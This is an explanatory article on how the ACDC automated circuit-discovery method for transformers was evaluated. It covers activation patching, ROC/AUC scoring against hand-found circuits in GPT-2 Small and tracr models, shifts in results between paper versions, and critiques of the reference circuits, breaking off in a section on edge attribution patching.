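# How ACDC automated circuit discovery was evaluated, and whether the evaluation is valid

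## What does ACDC do, and how is its output scored?

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) is an algorithm for finding the internal connections of a neural network that produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network runs. Researchers had searched for such connections by hand until Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their main test was to run ACDC on behaviours that other researchers had already traced and count how many of the same connections it found. *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Prakash (2024), attributes ACDC's reputation more to this framing than to the algorithm itself.

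ACDC automates only part of circuit discovery. A researcher still has to choose the behaviour, write prompts that bring it out, and decide how finely to divide the model into components. After ACDC returns its connections, someone has to work out what each surviving component does.

### The computational graph and activation patching

The models here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and usually an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and all later components take their input from this sum. At the end, the model converts the sum into a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and then converts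 the logits into probabilities.

A computational graph represents the model's components as nodes, with an edge from one component to another wherever the first one's output enters the second one's input. The residual stream carries an early head's output to every later component, not just the next layer, so the number of edges grows quickly. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 32,923 edges when each head's three inputs (query, key and value) are counted separately. A circuit is a subgraph said to be responsible for one behaviour.

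The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference (the right name's logit minus the wrong name's) averaged 3.56.

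To find the edges behind this behavior, researchers need a second prompt that lacks the information in question. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues use sentences with three unrelated names, such as one where Alice and Bob go to the store and Charlie hands over the drink. This corrupted input has the same grammar as the original, but no name occurs twice, so there is no longer a single sensible answer. Activation patching runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its internal signals, then runs it on the original prompt with one signal overwritten by its saved value. If "Mary" becomes less likely, the signal carried information that contributed to that prediction. If nothing changes, either the signal was irrelevant or another part of the model compensated for its loss. Patching a single edge is more precise than patching a whole component, because only one receiver gets the corrupted value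 and the others still get the original.

The result depends on the pair of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that patching finds only components that process the difference between the two. If the corrupted sentence had kept Mary and John and only made Mary the giver, patching would find components that identify which of the two names is the indirect object, but it could miss components that only detect that a name occurs twice. The paper suggests changing all the names to find all the relevant components, as the Alice, Bob and Charlie prompts do.

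Ablation methods also differ in what they write over the signal. Resample ablation uses the value from a corrupted prompt, mean ablation uses an average over many prompts, and zero ablation uses 0. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a signal's usual average as a fixed offset. They used means taken over the three-name sentences. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling because they argue that zeros and means push the model too far from any state it could really be in, though they also ran their experiments with zeros.

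### The algorithm step by step

ACDC repeats edge patching over the whole graph and makes each deletion permanent. Call the full graph G and the subgraph that remains at any moment H. To run H on a prompt, ACDC feeds the original prompt to the model and overwrites every edge missing from H with its value on the corrupted prompt. It then measures how far H's next-token probabilities are from the full model's, using the KL divergence. If the full model gives token t probability p(t) and H gives it q(t), this is the sum over all tokens of p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)), which is zero only when the two distributions agree. D_KL(G||H) is the average over all the prompts. The search runs like this:

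1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts, save all the signals, and set H equal to G.
2. Put the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Remove the edge provisionally, which gives H_new, and run the prompts again.
4. Delete the edge for good if D_KL(G||H_new) − D_KL(G||H) < τ. Otherwise put it back.
5. After the last node, return H.

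Because ACDC works backwards from the output, removing some edges can lead it to remove others. Once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing that enters it can affect the output, so each of its incoming edges scores exactly zero and ACDC removes those too.

The threshold τ controls how many edges remain. On a task about Python code, in a small model with 1,377 edges, τ = 0.095 left 34 edges and τ = 0.005 left 258. The threshold limits the increase in divergence from each deletion, but these increases (the differences in step 4) add up over the run, so the final divergence can reach almost τ times the number of deleted edges. The run with τ = 0.095 ended at a divergence of 1.2, more than twelve times the threshold.

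ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests. An IOI search that did not split queries, keys and values took 8 minutes on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, while searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. The user can choose the order in which ACDC tests the edges into a node. Conmy and colleagues normally went from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones, but in one task they got better results by reversing the order of the heads.

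### The OR gate

The order in which ACDC tests edges matters because it never restores an edge it has deleted. Conmy and colleagues show this with a toy transformer that has one layer and two attention heads. The heads send signals x and y to an MLP, which computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. When x and y are each 0 or 1, the MLP computes a logical OR, since the result is 1 if either input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

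The test uses zero ablation and a single prompt on which x = y = 1. With both edges in place, the MLP outputs 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1. Removing the first edge sets x to 0, but the output is unchanged at 1 − ReLU(0) = 1, so ACDC deletes the edge. With the first edge gone, removing the second changes the output to 1 − ReLU(1) = 0, so ACDC keeps it. The final circuit reproduces the output perfectly but contains only half of the mechanism.

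Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, where "backup" heads take over copying the right name to the output when the researchers ablate the heads that normally do it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of these as OR gates, though backups tend to be lossy. In one study, the backups replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so patching could still detect the other 30%. The toy example is therefore the extreme case for the main heads, which ACDC should usually keep if τ is low enough. ACDC is more likely to drop the backups, because removing one while the main heads still work changes little. The hand-found IOI circuit includes the backups, so every backup edge that ACDC drops counts as a miss.

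Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) generalise this point in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. A greedy search that corrupts edges in a clean run finds every input to an AND gate but only one input to an OR gate, and the search order determines which one. A search that restores clean signals in a corrupted run finds every input to an OR gate but only one to an AND gate. They therefore test each edge both ways. When they ran ACDC on IOI, 1,000-edge circuits from the usual one-way search differed from one another by about 22 more edges, on average, than circuits from the two-way search. Removing the two-way circuits from the model also did more damage than removing the one-way circuits. But the two-way circuits on their own reproduced the model's output no better than the one-way circuits did, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show directly that the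 two-way circuits are better.

### The two rival methods

Conmy and colleagues adapted two pruning methods to compare with ACDC. One of them, Subnetwork Probing (SP), gives each component a mask value between 0 (fully corrupted) and 1 (intact) and adjusts all the values together by gradient descent. The objective penalises KL divergence and, with a weight λ, the number of components kept. At the end, SP rounds every mask value to 0 or 1.

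Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) scores each component and keeps the k highest-scoring ones, without a search. To score a component, it multiplies the change in the component's output between the original and the corrupted prompt by the gradient of the metric with respect to that output, then averages the absolute value over the prompts.

Neither SP nor HISP solved the OR gate. SP found one of the two inputs along with several unnecessary nodes. HISP found neither input because the ReLU's gradient is zero at x = y = 1. Both methods select components rather than edges, so Conmy and colleagues count every edge between two kept components as selected. This puts both methods at a disadvantage when edges are scored, so the paper also reports scores by component.

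### The five reference circuits

The test requires behaviours whose complete circuits have already been described, and it uses five. Researchers found three of the circuits by hand in trained language models. The other two come from tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a small transformer, so the algorithm is known in advance.

| Task | Model | Behaviour | Edges in the reference circuit |
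|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | Complete the sentence with the name that occurs once | 1,041 of about 32,900 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 Small | After "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", give a number above 17 | 262 of about 32,900 |
| Docstring | 4-layer transformer without MLPs | Give the next argument name in a Python function's documentation | 37 of 1,377 |
| tracr-xproportion | Compiled transformer | Give the share of "x" among the tokens so far | 10 |
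| tracr-reverse | Compiled 3-layer transformer | Reverse a list | 15 |

The counts for GPT-2 Small are large partly because the original researchers described groups of heads, and Conmy and colleagues generally connected every member of one group to every member of the next. The tracr models output numbers or lists rather than probabilities over words, so the distance between the correct output and the circuit's output replaces the KL divergence.

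### The ROC test

Conmy and colleagues want to know whether a method finds the subgraph that implements the behaviour, and whether it leaves out components that play no part. They turn this into a classification problem. Each edge of the full graph is either in the reference circuit or outside it, and the method has labelled it in or out. Two rates follow:

- true-positive rate = reference edges the method kept ÷ all reference edges
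- false-positive rate = other edges the method kept ÷ all other edges

Running ACDC at one value of τ gives one point on a plot of true positive rate against false positive rate. Sweeping τ gives a series of points, as does sweeping λ for SP or k for HISP. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve goes only through the Pareto frontier, the points where no other setting improves one rate without worsening the other. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the sweep as a number between 0 and 1.

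Conmy and colleagues fill the gaps between points on the frontier pessimistically. Joining neighbouring points with a straight line would imply intermediate results that the method never produced. auto_circuit's *Roc plot*, a documentation page from an open-source library for circuit discovery, has code for a curve of this kind. Each line runs horizontally first and then vertically, so the true-positive rate stays the same until the curve reaches a point with a higher rate.

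This makes the AUC harder to interpret than usual. The following example is not in the paper and takes only the edge counts from it. Suppose a method has only one setting, which gives a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 1% on IOI. Of the 32,923 edges, 1,041 are in the reference circuit and 31,882 are outside it. The method therefore finds about 520 correct edges and 319 incorrect ones, so 62% of the edges in its circuit are correct. A random selection of the same number of edges would contain about 27 correct ones.

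The AUC for this result is poor. The pessimistic curve stays at 0 until the false-positive rate reaches 0.01, then jumps to 0.5 and stays there, so its area is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. Connecting the points with straight lines would have given about 0.745. Random guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5 on an ordinary ROC plot, but it gives less under the pessimistic rule unless the sweep has a great many settings. A method that keeps each edge at random with probability p lands near the point (p, p), and a single such point has a pessimistic area of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Extra settings can raise a pessimistic AUC but never lower it, so part of any difference between two methods may come from how many settings were tried for each.

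A high AUC can also overstate how accurate a recovered circuit is. Suppose a method recovers all 262 Greater-Than edges with a false positive rate of 1%. Its AUC is at least 0.99, but 1% of the 32,661 remaining edges is about 327, so more than half of the edges it returned are wrong.

Most of the area also comes from circuits too large to be useful. On IOI, any point with a false-positive rate above about 10% represents a circuit with more than a tenth of the model's edges, which is at least three times the size of the reference circuit. These points cover roughly nine-tenths of the plot's width. Conmy and colleagues do not expect runs that produce such large circuits to matter much for circuit discovery, but those runs supplied most of the points on their frontiers.

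## How well did ACDC recover the known circuits, and how much did the settings matter?

ACDC's best-known results come from single runs that returned small circuits with no incorrect edges. On Greater-Than, Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges and that all 68 belong to the hand-found circuit. A random draw of 68 edges would contain about half a correct edge on average. But the hand-found circuit has 262 edges, a figure their abstract omits, so ACDC found only about 26% of it.

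The IOI run had a similar outcome. With the KL divergence and τ = 0.0575, ACDC returned nine of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, all of them among the 26 in the hand-found circuit. That is about 35% of the circuit's heads, while nine heads picked at random would have included one or two of them. Conmy and colleagues used 50 sentences from a single template and the coarser graph of their 8-minute search. They say the nine heads are enough to do the task, but in one passage of their appendix they count Previous Token Heads, which carry information from each token to the next position, among the nine, and in the next passage they say the circuit has none.

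The closest match was on Docstring, where ACDC at τ = 0.095 returned a circuit with 34 edges, compared with 37 in the reference circuit. ACDC found five of the eight main heads that the original researchers had named, plus one that they later added to their circuit. Of the three it missed, two turned out to be irrelevant on these prompts, and the researchers had described the third as helpful but not essential.

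### Scores across the whole sweep

Those results come from single runs. The table gives edge-level AUCs for whole sweeps of the settings, taken from the final version of *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). "Corrupted" means resample ablation and "zero" means zero ablation. The task metric is logit difference for IOI and Docstring, the difference in probability between right and wrong years for Greater-Than, and distance from the correct output for the tracr models.

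| Metric | Task | ACDC, corrupted | SP, corrupted | HISP, corrupted | ACDC, zero | SP, zero | HISP, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |
| KL | Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
| KL | IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Task | Docstring | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 | 0.929 | 0.482 | 0.821 |
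| Task | Greater-Than | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 | 0.491 | 0.639 | 0.706 |
| Task | IOI | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |
| Task | tracr-xproportion | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Task | tracr-reverse | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

With the KL divergence and corrupted inputs, ACDC scores highest on all three language tasks. With the task metric, it scores highest only on Docstring, while SP scores highest on Greater-Than and HISP on IOI. If each method uses whichever metric gives it the higher score on each task, ACDC still scores highest on all three, but only by 0.03 to 0.04.

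The headline Greater-Than run used the task metric, with τ = 0.01585. Across the whole sweep, that metric gave ACDC an AUC of only 0.461, well below both rival methods. This is compatible with the headline result, which had a false-positive rate of 0 and a true-positive rate of 0.26. That run alone secures an area of 0.26 under the pessimistic curve, and all the other thresholds together added only about 0.2. With the task metric, ACDC could find part of the circuit without false positives, but it did badly when it had to return more of it.

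Conmy and colleagues also write that ACDC did best on tracr-reverse. This is true only for zero ablation. With corrupted inputs, ACDC scored 0.200 and HISP scored 0.577 in their table.

Scoring by component gives similar results on the language tasks. With the KL divergence and corrupted inputs, ACDC scored higher than SP on all three: 0.950 against 0.928 on Docstring, 0.890 against 0.827 on Greater-Than, and 0.880 against 0.842 on IOI. With the task metric, SP scored slightly higher on all three.

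The table compares ACDC with only two other methods. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared it with another, edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every edge at once, then keeps the edges with the largest estimates. This takes only two forward passes and one backward pass in total, much less compute than ACDC. Edge attribution patching had the highest AUC on two of the same three language tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence had the highest on the other.

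### How the ranking changed between versions

In version 3 of the paper, ACDC had an average AUC of 0.596, clearly behind SP at 0.692 but ahead of HISP at 0.407. But in version 4, the final one, Conmy and colleagues call ACDC the best method overall.

The older averages match the mean of five edge-level scores with corrupted inputs: the KL scores for the three language tasks and the task-metric scores for the two tracr tasks. The same calculation on the final table gives about 0.72 for ACDC, 0.66 for SP and 0.71 for HISP. ACDC comes first, but it leads HISP by less than 0.01. Averaging the component-level scores the same way puts HISP first with 0.77, while ACDC and SP each get 0.76.

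Nearly all of ACDC's gain came from Docstring, where its score with the KL divergence rose from 0.434 to 0.982. Its IOI score barely changed (0.868 to 0.869), and its Greater-Than score fell slightly (0.883 to 0.853). HISP gained far more than ACDC, rising from 0.239 to 0.789 on IOI and from 0.183 to 0.805 on Docstring. SP's score did not change on Docstring but fell from 0.888 to 0.823 on IOI.

The note to version 3 announced a bug fix, but it is unclear how much of the change in scores came from the fix. Different sweep settings could also have changed the scores. HISP's new scores do fit better with the success of edge attribution patching, because HISP does nearly the same calculation on components instead of edges.

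The final version of *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* still describes Docstring as the exception to the KL divergence's good performance, and says that ACDC works better there with the task metric. That was true of the earlier scores, which were 0.434 for the KL divergence and 0.972 for the task metric. In the final table, the KL divergence is slightly ahead, with 0.982.

The older figures were also still being cited after they had been replaced. In course notes by Atkinson and Prakash, published a year after version 4, David Atkinson calls ACDC's results "relatively poor, especially compared to subgraph probing" (he means SP). The notes cite the older averages of 0.596 and 0.692 and single out Docstring and tracr-reverse as especially weak. The final table supports the criticism of ACDC's result on tracr-reverse with corrupted inputs, but it gives ACDC the highest Docstring score of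 the three methods and a higher average than SP.

### The case for the KL divergence

ACDC's scores depend heavily on the metric, so it matters whether there is a reason to prefer the KL divergence other than that it scored well. Conmy and colleagues argue that task metrics reward the wrong thing. To use one in ACDC, they change only the rule for deleting an edge. Let F(H) be a score that is lower when the circuit H does the task better, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed. They considered three rules:

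- **Maximise performance:** delete the edge if F(H_new) − F(H) < τ.
- **Match the full model G:** delete it if |F(H_new) − F(G)| − |F(H) − F(G)| < τ.
- **Keep anything that matters:** delete it if |F(H_new) − F(H)| < τ.

Maximising can reward a circuit for doing the task better than the model it is supposed to describe. A circuit that favours "Mary" over "John" more strongly than GPT-2 Small does gets a better score, even though it describes GPT-2 Small less accurately. In an earlier version of the paper, Conmy and colleagues describe early experiments in which SP, trained to maximise the logit difference on IOI, produced circuits with values as high as 20, which makes the right name about 485 million times as probable as the wrong one. These circuits did not resemble the one found by hand. ACDC never went above 7 in its own runs with this metric.

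Matching the full model should prevent this, but Conmy and colleagues found it unstable. In one IOI run of an early version of ACDC, the logit difference moved between 1.5 and 5.0, above and below the 3.55 that they give for comparison. When the circuit's logit difference is below the target, removing a helpful edge worsens the match, so ACDC tends to keep the edge, but when it is above the target, removing the same edge improves the match, so ACDC deletes it. Whether an edge survives therefore depends on when ACDC tests it. The range of 1.5 to 5.0 somewhat overstates the problem, though, because the large spikes in the plot occur when ACDC provisionally removes an important edge and then restores it.

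The KL divergence avoids this problem because the full model scores zero and no circuit can score lower, so minimising it means matching the model. It also works for any next-token prediction task, without anyone specifying right and wrong answers.

A circuit found with the KL divergence can still have a higher logit difference than the full model. On Docstring, the full model's mean logit difference is 0.48, and ACDC's 258-edge circuit, found with the KL divergence, reached 0.58. A circuit that ACDC found by maximising the logit difference reached only 0.32.

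Heimersheim and Nanda take a different view of metrics from the ACDC paper, which Heimersheim also co-wrote. They trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, and they see the KL divergence as suited to comparing a model's full output rather than studying one task. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because their advice is about patching experiments that a researcher interprets. A researcher who sees the logit difference jump above the model's value can ask why, whereas ACDC under the maximising rule deletes the edge. But their point about full outputs suggests that using the KL divergence in ACDC has a drawback, because an edge can survive by affecting the probability of words unrelated to the task.

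### The negative heads

The hand-found IOI circuit includes two Negative Name Mover Heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head, both counted from zero), which lower the logit of the correct name. When ACDC maximised the logit difference, it did not find them at any threshold.

This follows from the deletion rule. Removing a negative head raises the logit difference, so a rule that maximises the logit difference always allows the removal. With the KL divergence, removing the head can count as damage because it moves the output away from the full model's, but ACDC keeps the edge only if the damage reaches τ.

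*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that ordinary patching experiments, with no greedy search, detected both of these heads when they used the logit difference. The same experiments missed 11.10 when they used the right name's probability instead. Unlike the logit difference, probability cannot go below zero, so if the corrupted prompt has already made the right name very unlikely, a negative head has almost no room to make it less likely. ACDC misses the negative heads because it combines the logit difference with a rule that looks for damage in only one direction.

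Keeping anything whose removal changes the metric a lot, whether up or down, did not help, although in principle it should have fixed this problem. On IOI with corrupted inputs, this rule gave worse ROC curves than maximising the logit difference, and much worse ones than using the KL divergence. Conmy and colleagues leave the problem open.

### The threshold

Even with the KL divergence, ACDC finds the negative heads only when τ is very low. At τ = 0.00398, about a fourteenth of the value in the nine-head run, it kept 443 edges of GPT-2 Small, including edges between the two negative heads. It also kept several heads outside the hand-found circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. These heads could be mistakes by ACDC or omissions by the original researchers, but a ROC test counts them as mistakes either way.

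The 443-edge run also helps to interpret the AUC of 0.869 on IOI. The reference circuit has 1,041 edges, so this run could have found at most 43% of them, even if every edge it kept had been correct. ACDC has to return a much larger circuit to recover most of the reference circuit.

Docstring shows the effect of the settings in more detail, because Conmy and colleagues measured several circuits in the same way:

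| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, KL, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, KL, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC, logit difference, τ = 0.067, zero ablation | 177 | 3.35 | −2.9 |
| Reference circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The 34-edge circuit most resembles the reference circuit, but it is a poor model of the behaviour. Its logit difference is negative, which means that on average it gives a wrong argument name a higher logit than the right one. The reference circuit's logit difference is also negative. Lowering τ to 0.005 makes the logit difference positive and recovers the supporting head that the 34-edge circuit lacks, but the resulting circuit has more than seven times as many edges. Maximising the logit difference recovers that head with only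 98 edges.

A researcher who chose τ by resemblance to the hand-found circuit would therefore pick a different value from one who chose it by output. A study of a new behaviour has no hand-found circuit to compare with, and ACDC has no rule for setting τ. A threshold that worked for one metric also can't be carried over to another, because τ is in the units of the metric.

### Ablation and edge order

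Using zeros instead of corrupted values changed ACDC's scores as much as changing the metric did. On the two tracr tasks, its AUC rose from 0.679 and 0.200 to a perfect 1.000, which is related to how tracr builds its models. On the language tasks, with the KL divergence as the metric, its AUC fell slightly on Docstring, from 0.853 to 0.701 on Greater-Than, and from 0.869 to 0.539 on IOI. SP did even worse with zeros on these tasks.

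Almost all of HISP's scores are identical to three decimal places under the two ablations. This is odd because HISP's formula uses the corrupted activations for only one of them. Its zero-ablation scores may not be a reliable comparison.

ACDC's average score over the five tasks is higher with zero ablation, about 0.83 against 0.72, but the difference comes entirely from two tiny compiled models.

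ACDC also did better in the tracr models when the graph was more detailed. When Conmy and colleagues ran it on individual neurons, it recovered both programs perfectly. For tracr-xproportion they used corrupted inputs, which gave only 0.679 when the nodes were whole components. They also had to randomise the signals that encode each token's position in the corrupted inputs. Otherwise position was the same in the original and corrupted prompts, and ACDC missed every component that depended only on it.

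The effect of edge order is harder to measure. Reversing the order of heads gave better circuits on the induction task, which has no reference circuit and so no AUC. The AUC tables give one number for each combination of method, metric, task and ablation, with no spread across different orders or samples of prompts, so we can't tell whether ACDC's leads of 0.03 to 0.04 on the language tasks would hold under a different order.

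## Are the hand-found circuits a sound standard?

ACDC's test treats the hand-found circuits as correct, but Conmy and colleagues themselves say these circuits are not fully reliable. They expect the circuits to contain some unnecessary edges and to leave out more important ones. An algorithm therefore gets a miss for rightly dropping an unnecessary edge that is in the reference circuit, and a false positive for finding an important edge that the reference lacks.

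### Building the reference circuits

The original researchers mostly described heads and groups of heads, so Conmy and colleagues had to choose many of the edges themselves. For IOI, they started from a diagram by Wang and colleagues that sorts 26 attention heads into seven classes, with arrows between the classes. They joined every head in one class to every head in the next, and added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs, the input and the output. Wang and colleagues had not studied the MLPs in detail. Their early checks showed that GPT-2 Small could still do the task when any one MLP other than the first was removed, but not when all the later ones were removed together. They left further study of the MLPs to future work.

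The conversion also lost information about token positions. Wang and colleagues specified the position at which each head acts, and their circuit includes only 1.1% of all head-position pairs. ACDC's graph does not separate positions, so the same circuit becomes 26 of 144 heads, or 18%.

For Greater-Than, the original circuit connects every earlier component to the queries of certain heads in the middle layers. These connections would have made up more than half of the reference circuit. Conmy and colleagues connected only the early MLPs to those queries, which they describe as a compromise. The figure of 262 edges depends on that decision.

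The Docstring edges are the least certain. The original researchers tested a set of eight heads with all the connections between them. They also suggested which edges mattered most, but had no software for testing individual edges. Conmy and colleagues reconstructed the 37-edge reference from those suggestions.

They then ran the three circuits on their own prompts. The IOI reference has a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model, and the Greater-Than reference has a probability difference of 72%, compared with 84%. Both retain roughly four-fifths or more of the full model's score. The Docstring reference has a logit difference of −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model. Using the eight heads with all their connections, 464 edges in total, raises this only to −0.62.

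ACDC's 98-edge Docstring circuit scores 0.32 and is closer to the full model than either hand-made version, including the one with 464 edges. But the ROC test counts at least 61 of its edges as mistakes, because the reference circuit has only 37.

### The position edge in the tracr model

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that even for compiled models, where researchers know exactly which program each one runs, the program does not determine which edges belong in the circuit.

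Their example is tracr-xproportion, a model with two layers and one attention head in each. The program doesn't use the first head or the second MLP, which leaves four nodes: the input, the first MLP, the second head and the output. The edge that runs directly from the input to the second head carries both token and position information, but the head uses only the positions.

The third token is in third place in every prompt. When resample ablation replaces the signal on this edge with its value from another prompt, the position information stays the same and so does the output. Zero ablation removes this information, and the output changes. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

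Conmy and colleagues included the edge in their reference, but their main runs used resample ablation, under which the edge has no effect. At any positive threshold, ACDC deletes edges that have no effect, so it could not have found this one in those runs. Miller and colleagues made a new reference for each of the two tracr tasks, containing only the edges that matter under resample ablation. All three algorithms then recovered both circuits perfectly. Miller and colleagues had also adapted SP and HISP to select edges instead of components, which gave those two algorithms a second advantage.

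If this explanation is right, ACDC's low tracr scores with corrupted inputs (0.679 and 0.200) are weak evidence of its ability to find circuits, because the edges it cannot find limit its maximum AUC. For example, finding three of the 15 edges in the tracr-reverse circuit with no false positives would give an AUC of exactly 0.200, although other curves could give the same AUC.

Miller and colleagues' explanation works only if the runs behind the AUCs did not randomise the position signals. Conmy and colleagues say they did randomise them for the corrupted tracr inputs. If that includes these runs, resampling would have changed the signal on the disputed edge, and ACDC should have kept it. The randomisation is described in an appendix that also covers the neuron-level runs, and it is unclear which runs the description applies to.

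The same choice arises in language models. On IOI, zero ablation destroys the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include whatever provides it. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Wang and colleagues evaluated their circuit with mean ablation of heads at particular positions, while ACDC resamples edges at every position. We should therefore expect some disagreement between the two circuits even if neither contains an error. The Greater-Than evaluation is the closest to ACDC's, because the original researchers also resampled from corrupted prompts at all positions, although they patched whole paths instead of single edges.

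### Testing the circuits directly

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whether the reference circuits themselves have three properties that an ideal circuit should have. They kept ACDC's experimental set-up and used the five circuits from its ROC test, plus one for induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

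The first property is that the circuit preserves the mechanism. If it does, the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. A circuit fails if the share of prompts on which it does better is reliably more than 10 percentage points from 50%. The second property is localisation. Without the circuit, the rest of the model should be unable to do the task, so its scores should have no statistical relationship with the full model's scores.

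The third property is minimality, which means the circuit has no redundant edges. Shi and colleagues remove each edge in turn and measure the change in the circuit's score. For comparison, they add random paths to the circuit and remove an edge from one of them. An edge counts as redundant if the effect of removing it reliably fails to exceed the effects of 90% of these comparison removals.

| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Preservation | Localisation | Minimality |
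|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tracr circuits | Same performance as the model | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Reported both ways |

The paper contradicts itself about whether the Docstring circuit is minimal. The main results section says it is, but an appendix says that only the induction and tracr circuits passed the minimality test, and that fewer than half of the Docstring edges had a significant effect.

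The preservation test is very strict because it measures how often a circuit does worse than the model, not by how much. A circuit that scored 1% below the model on every prompt would fail completely. The localisation test could be too lenient, since a circuit passes whenever the test fails to detect a relationship. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses a real one.

The minimality results are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues removed edges from the references, starting with the least important, and found that they could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% of the IOI circuit without making either less faithful to the model. ACDC's best-known result is the 68 correct edges it found on Greater-Than. These are 26% of the 262-edge reference, but if only half of the reference matters, they could be as much as 52% of the part that does. But a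 reference with many unnecessary edges also makes it easier to avoid false positives.

The hand-found circuits are still much better than chance. The IOI and Greater-Than references reproduced the model's behaviour more faithfully than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits in trained models also did more damage than removing a random set of edges of the same size from outside that circuit.

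Of these four, the induction circuit did best, and it is the only one that ACDC found. This is weaker evidence for ACDC than it sounds, because the circuit comes from a two-layer model without MLPs, and Shi and colleagues tested it with zero ablation, which ACDC had also used to find it. ACDC also deletes edges that have little effect, so a circuit it finds should do well on a minimality test.

### The worst cases

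A circuit can match the model well on average and still fail badly on some prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for such prompts in the three language tasks. It ran each reference circuit on a million pairs of original and corrupted prompts and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's for each pair. Garriga-Alonso also co-wrote the ACDC paper and the study by Shi and colleagues.

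They did this in two ways. In the matched version, they paired an original prompt with a corrupted one that differed from it only in the ways it did in ACDC's data, so both prompts in an IOI pair had the same place and object. In the mixed version, they paired any original prompt with any corrupted one.

| Reference circuit | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: maximum | Mixed: mean | Mixed: maximum |
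|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |

The mixed version is arguably unfair, because it changes information that the researchers kept fixed when they found the circuits. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the published explanation of IOI does not involve the place or the object, so changing them should not matter.

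The IOI and Docstring circuits have serious failures even in the matched version. In one IOI prompt, Stephen and Jacob are at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The full model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob" with a logit more than 6 points above its next choice. The circuit did especially badly on prompts about kisses and necklaces, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active for romantic objects. This is still a guess, because the data contain only eight objects and four of the ten worst mixed pairs are about giving someone a basketball.

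The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Even in the ten cases where it matched the model worst, its most likely answers were all valid years. But it failed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests. These results are compatible because a circuit can reproduce the model even if it includes unnecessary edges. The Greater-Than reference's main fault seems to be that it is too large, whereas the Docstring reference seems to lack edges that the model needs.

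### Why did an approximation beat ACDC?

Edge attribution patching (EAP) raises a different doubt about the standard. EAP avoids running the model again for each edge by estimating the change in the metric L from its gradient, where e_clean is the edge's original signal and e_corr the corrupted one:

estimated effect = (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean

This estimate would be exact if the metric changed linearly as the signal moved from one value to the other. EAP ranks the edges by the absolute value of the estimate.

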